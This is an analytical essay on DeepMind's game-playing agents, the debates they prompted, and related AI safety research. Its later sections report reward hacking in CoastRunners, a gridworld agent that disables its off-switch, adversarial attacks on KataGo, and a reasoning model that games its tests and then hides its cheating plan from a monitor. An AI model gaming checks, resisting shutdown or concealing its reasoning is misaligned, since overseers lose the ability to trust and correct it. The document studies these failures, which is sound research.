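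When *Nature* published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, six months after DeepMind submitted it, it was already widely accepted that programs could beat people at Go. The paper showed that a program could do so without learning from human games, a result that Satinder Singh and co-authors discussed in an accompanying commentary. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI warned against assuming that this growth would soon stop, and called for work on safety and misuse to begin at once. However, the figure measures how much computing companies were willing to buy, and is little guide to how much more capable their programs became.

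DeepMind posted its AlphaZero result online in December 2017, a year before the journal *Science* published the reviewed version. In *AlphaZero*, a forum comment on the later version, the pseudonymous writer gwern saw "no important differences" apart from simpler and longer training and replies to critics. The early release suggests that DeepMind no longer needed *Nature* to get attention. It is not a controlled test, though, since the company was already famous, largely because of AlphaGo, and chess has a large following of its own.

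DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating professionals in January 2019 and published the *Nature* paper on 30 October, the reverse of the order for AlphaGo. DeepMind had tightened the playing conditions in the meantime, so the paper reported a fairer test than the one the public had already seen.

The publicity was still generous. The journal's press release, as carried by Nature Asia, called AlphaStar the first program to reach the top tier of human performance in a professional esport "without simplifying the game". DeepMind similarly announced that it was the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". These qualifiers matter because, as Science Media Center Germany's *KI ist im Computerspiel StarCraft II besser als 99,8 Prozent der Spieler* points out, other programs had already beaten professionals at the video game Dota 2, though only in a restricted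 version. The "top tier" was the Grandmaster league, which includes many players well below the world's best.

### The "AlphaGo shock"

The most direct evidence of changed perceptions comes from South Korea, Lee Sedol's home country. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* mentions headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and quotes a Korean Go correspondent as saying that "many people drank alcohol" on the night after a defeat.

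Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced an investment in AI. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* gives the sum as 1 trillion won over five years, part of it to support a research centre that several private companies were setting up near Seoul. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, citing *Nature*'s news report, quotes Park as calling the country "ironically lucky" because Koreans had learned in time from the "AlphaGo shock" how much AI mattered.

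Parts of the plan probably existed before the match, since a government can hardly design a five-year programme in two days. President Park also had reason to link her policy to an event watched across the country. Still, Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, saw a change. He told the NZ Herald that South Korea had paid little attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it had since become "a popular government catchphrase". He thought the country was still well behind others.

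China published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to enter the space race. A plan of that size takes longer than two months to prepare, so AlphaGo's earlier match with Lee Sedol is a likelier influence than the one with Ke Jie. Kai-Fu Lee's account is an investor's recollection and doesn't document what officials discussed.

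All this evidence is testimony from people who lived through the events. It supports the claim that AlphaGo changed minds, but it doesn't show how many or for how long, because none of it compares the same people's opinions before and after the match.

### Two views from 2026

Ten years later, people still disagree about what AlphaGo started. Hassabis writes that it opened "the modern era in artificial intelligence" and showed that the technology was ready for real scientific problems. The many successors he lists include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry; AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements; and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer algorithms.

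Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, is more restrained. She writes that DeepMind built AlphaGo from "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to her students, and that the only technical problem with Go was its scale. The achievement was combining existing methods on a very large scale, with a lot of careful engineering. She largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who calls AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program" in the documentary *AlphaGo*.

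Simple parts can produce a result that is hard to explain. Eric Jang, who worked on neural networks for robots and later rebuilt AlphaGo, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had always puzzled him how a network of about ten layers could stand in for such a deep search.

Dean agrees with Hassabis that some later systems descend from AlphaGo, including AlphaProof, AlphaTensor, which finds faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev, which does the same for sorting. She credits such specialised systems with improvements of 5 to 30 percent in their fields. MuZero's more general method brought gains of about 4 percent in compressing YouTube videos and in managing memory on chips. But she doubts that the ideas behind AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve came from AlphaGo, despite their names.

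Hassabis and Dean may not disagree about AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it mainly on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, with no self-play and no tree search. Hassabis credits AlphaGo's success with giving DeepMind the confidence to attempt the problem, not with supplying the method. But he lists AlphaEvolve among the applications of AlphaGo's "groundbreaking approach". In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Like AlphaGo, it searches a huge space with a neural network's help, but evolutionary algorithms had worked in much the same way for decades. Dean's doubt about this link is well founded, and Hassabis has an interest in tracing later work back to AlphaGo because he heads the company that built both systems.

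Both retrospectives begin in Seoul rather than with the *Nature* paper. Hassabis published his on 10 March, the tenth anniversary of move 37, and does not mention the journal. Dean discusses the paper only when she explains how the program worked.

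## What did the results add to debates about general agents and the risks of reinforcement learning?

DQN showed that a single algorithm could learn a wide range of tasks, as Mnih and colleagues had intended, but it did not produce a single agent that could do them all. DQN needed a separate network for each Atari game, and AlphaZero needed one each for chess, shogi and Go. For every new game, people had to supply the environment and the reward, then run the training again.

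An agent that plays all the games has to use the same weights for each one. In 2022 DeepMind built Gato, which used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned by imitation, largely from recordings of specialist agents, so it didn't show that one agent could discover all those skills by trial and error. Nobody had built an agent like Gato in 2017, and people argued instead over what narrow programs implied about the general ones that might follow.

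### Three readings of AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a very fast rise in which one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely. He expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which companies across the economy would develop, so no single project could get far ahead.

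Yudkowsky reopened the argument in October 2017 with *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, in which he argued that the program counted against Hanson's view. It used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better without it. It was also simpler than the first AlphaGo and came from a single laboratory. Yudkowsky's original case for foom had relied mostly on AI that improves its own design. But Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years without redesigning themselves, and he concluded that abilities could jump even without self-improvement.

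Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. His argument is weakest where it extends from Go to everything else. AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator and a definite result for every game, neither of which an engineer or a doctor has. Yudkowsky expected this objection and wanted anyone who relied on it to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. His two-year figure also overstates the jump, because Go programs had been gaining about one handicap stone a year since 2008.

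Hanson replied that the dispute was about one system's abilities across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and Hanson expected any system with broad abilities to need such combinations too. He had answered similar claims about the first AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software*, where he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps and that big leaps are rare.

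Hanson's reply also has a weak point. AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated combination of human game records, handcrafted features and rollouts, rather than just adding a tool, and it played better than the combination had. This is at least some evidence against his view, though Go is only one case. A reader of the exchange suggested that a fairer test would be whether AI systems kept gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complex.

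In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a model for building aligned systems, meaning systems that do what people intend. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people want, and for most real tasks nobody knows how to write one. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the results of a tree search. Christiano suggested replacing that search with some way of thinking for longer. For example, a question-answering system might split a hard question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. Training would teach it to give the combined answer directly, and the improved system could then take on harder questions. If the system is aligned at the start and every round of longer thinking keeps it aligned, it should end up both capable and aligned.

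That last condition is essential, and Christiano noted that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not meet it. Readers of his post added that the training step could introduce faults even if the longer thinking were sound. They also pointed out that every game of Go ends with a winner, which corrects the network when its evaluations drift, while a system that trains on its own answers may have no such check. Yudkowsky later objected that a large group of well-meaning parts can carry out a harmful plan if no part understands the whole. Christiano answered that harm would have to come from some part of the process optimising for the wrong thing. He hoped to combine weak systems without creating such a process, but acknowledged that this might not work.

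### What language models changed

The most important evidence since then comes from large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. A simple, standard network with a lot of computing power was beating more specialised programs at their own tasks. One such model handles a very broad range of tasks with a single set of weights, so it is hard to dismiss as a narrow tool.

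Yudkowsky has so far been closer to the truth about the need for complexity, but two other developments favour Hanson. Language models learn from accumulated human knowledge instead of discarding it, and several companies have produced strong models at about the same time, so no laboratory has moved far ahead of the rest of the world.

Reinforcement learning then returned as a later stage of training. In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in *Nature*. For a first version, its researchers rewarded a language model for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without showing it how to reason. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to check its own work. As with AlphaGo Zero, nobody had to demonstrate the method, because the result could be checked automatically. But DeepSeek's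 model had already learned from human text, while AlphaGo Zero started from random weights.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience and depend less on human data. He left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence around this idea. The company will have to find good rewards for tasks that, unlike Go, have no clear winner.

ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring a general agent than the Atari experiments did. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the aim as it plays. People could solve all of the games, while leading models scored under 1% at launch. By November a leading model had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Unlike DQN, the leading models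 use the same weights for every game, but much of their breadth comes from training on text, which none of DeepMind's four papers used.

### Game-playing agents as test subjects

Agents like DQN also gave safety researchers something to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned general worries about AI into practical research problems, using a cleaning robot as the main example. One is reward misspecification. If the reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can earn it by switching off its camera. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

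Later that year Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a real case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but outscored human players by about 20% on average.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers agents that people sometimes have to stop. If an agent loses reward when it is stopped, it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, computes its targets from the best next action, so the target stays the same when a person overrides what the agent does next. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action actually taken, so interruptions lower the value it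 learns for the situations that led to them. A simple change to Sarsa can fix this. The proof assumes that the agent tries everything often enough to learn accurate values, which a neural network does not guarantee.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight games, on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares, that test for problems like these. The agent receives a reward, while a second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers want, including acting safely. In four of the games, the two scores differ.

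One of the four games has an off-switch. The agent's path to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the game. It can disable the off-switch by first stepping on a button, but that makes the route longer. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and a game lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 14. The direct route earns 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. The detour always earns 36, so an agent that maximises reward will disable its own off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't help here, because the game holds the agent in place instead of overriding its actions.

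Another game is a small version of CoastRunners. A boat gets 3 points whenever it enters a marked square moving clockwise, and it can earn as many points by moving back and forth over one square as by sailing round the track.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents on every game: Rainbow, an improved DQN, and A2C, a close relative of A3C. They trained each agent 20 times, for 1 million steps each time, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. In the four games where the reward differed from what the designers wanted, both agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither agent could find out what the hidden score measured, so these games mainly illustrate what standard reinforcement learning lacks. The other four games are a fairer test of the agents because the reward matched what the designers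 wanted, and both agents still struggled to reach the best possible score. In one of these games, a bridge over lava moves by a single square between training and the test.

If writing a good reward is so hard, an agent could learn the reward from people instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 workshop paper. The agents never saw the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network learned to assign rewards that would predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions:

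P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Elo ratings work the same way.

Human judges compared 5,500 pairs of clips per game, which took about five hours. The researchers also used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. With 3,300 of its comparisons, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. They never came close on Breakout, reaching only 20 points, or 50 with more comparisons. Human judges were usually about as useful as the simulated one or slightly less so. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained with human judges did better than A3C trained on the real score, because the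 judges gave credit for getting closer to other cars, which an agent rarely passes by chance. In Q*bert, the agent trained with human judges never got past the first level. Each game had only one run with human judges, so comparisons with those runs are rough.

A learned reward can also be misspecified. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. The method later had far more influence outside games. OpenAI used a version of it to train the language model behind ChatGPT, released in 2022.

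### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, the reward for winning matches what the designers want, but a program can still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for them in KataGo, a strong open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's approach. They trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position, but it could not see the weights and could make only legal moves.

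The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules of computer Go put the attacker ahead. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely.

Their second attacker found a more persistent weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo lost 97% of these games with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

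The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. DeepMind's league was designed to handle this kind of circle in StarCraft. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used for KataGo, but a person can learn the trick from its games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did so and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a kind of advantage that programs had needed to beat professionals before AlphaGo.

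David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network trains on few rings of stones because they are rare in self-play, and that what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. He gave this explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to fix the problem.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Wu had already added ring positions to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. Finally, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the convolutional layers were to blame. The first two defences worked well against attackers that KataGo had already met. The researchers then trained new ones:

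| Defence | KataGo's or new program's simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

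All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring trick. The defences made attacks harder, and the drop from 81% to 4% shows that more search can defeat some attackers. But the attacker in that case needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result. Its network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, cut the attack's estimated success rate from 70% to 24%. But the estimate comes from 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues' experience suggests that a newly trained attacker would do better. Wang's and Tseng's teams both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, but neither tested this.

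Recent work finds related problems in smaller games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the options available to agents trained by self-play, including DQN. In the largest version of a simplified poker game, a well-chosen removal was 4.8 times as effective as a random one, and more training did not help the agents recover. An ordinary opponent cannot remove a player's options, so this reveals less about normal play than the attacks on KataGo do. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that AlphaZero-style programs can become champions without becoming experts, meaning that they beat strong opponents but may miss the exact pattern behind perfect play in games where one exists.

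### The same problems in language models

Reinforcement learning has brought reward misspecification into language models too. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers self-play for programming, in which a challenger sets tasks and a solver attempts them. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver succeeds less often, but it gets a penalty if the solver never succeeds. This should produce tasks that the solver can only just complete. The paper's analysis shows that a sufficiently capable challenger can earn its reward without teaching the solver anything useful. For example, a task that the solver can complete only by a lucky guess could produce the right success rate. The argument is theoretical, but it shows why AlphaGo Zero's method does not transfer easily. In Go the reward is for winning, while the challenger's reward is for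 a success rate that only roughly indicates useful practice.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes reward misspecification that OpenAI researchers found in an actual training run. The model earned its reward when its code passed automatic tests, and it learned to make the tests end early or to skip them instead of solving the problem. This is the same kind of failure as in CoastRunners, and anyone who knew the game results could have expected it.

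The next finding was harder to foresee from games. The model often wrote its plan to cheat into its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning during training, the model learned to leave the plan out and often went on cheating. Leike and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2017 with a grid game that tested whether an agent would take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor was away. But in that game the agent received a signal showing whether the supervisor was present, and it had no written reasoning in which to hide anything.
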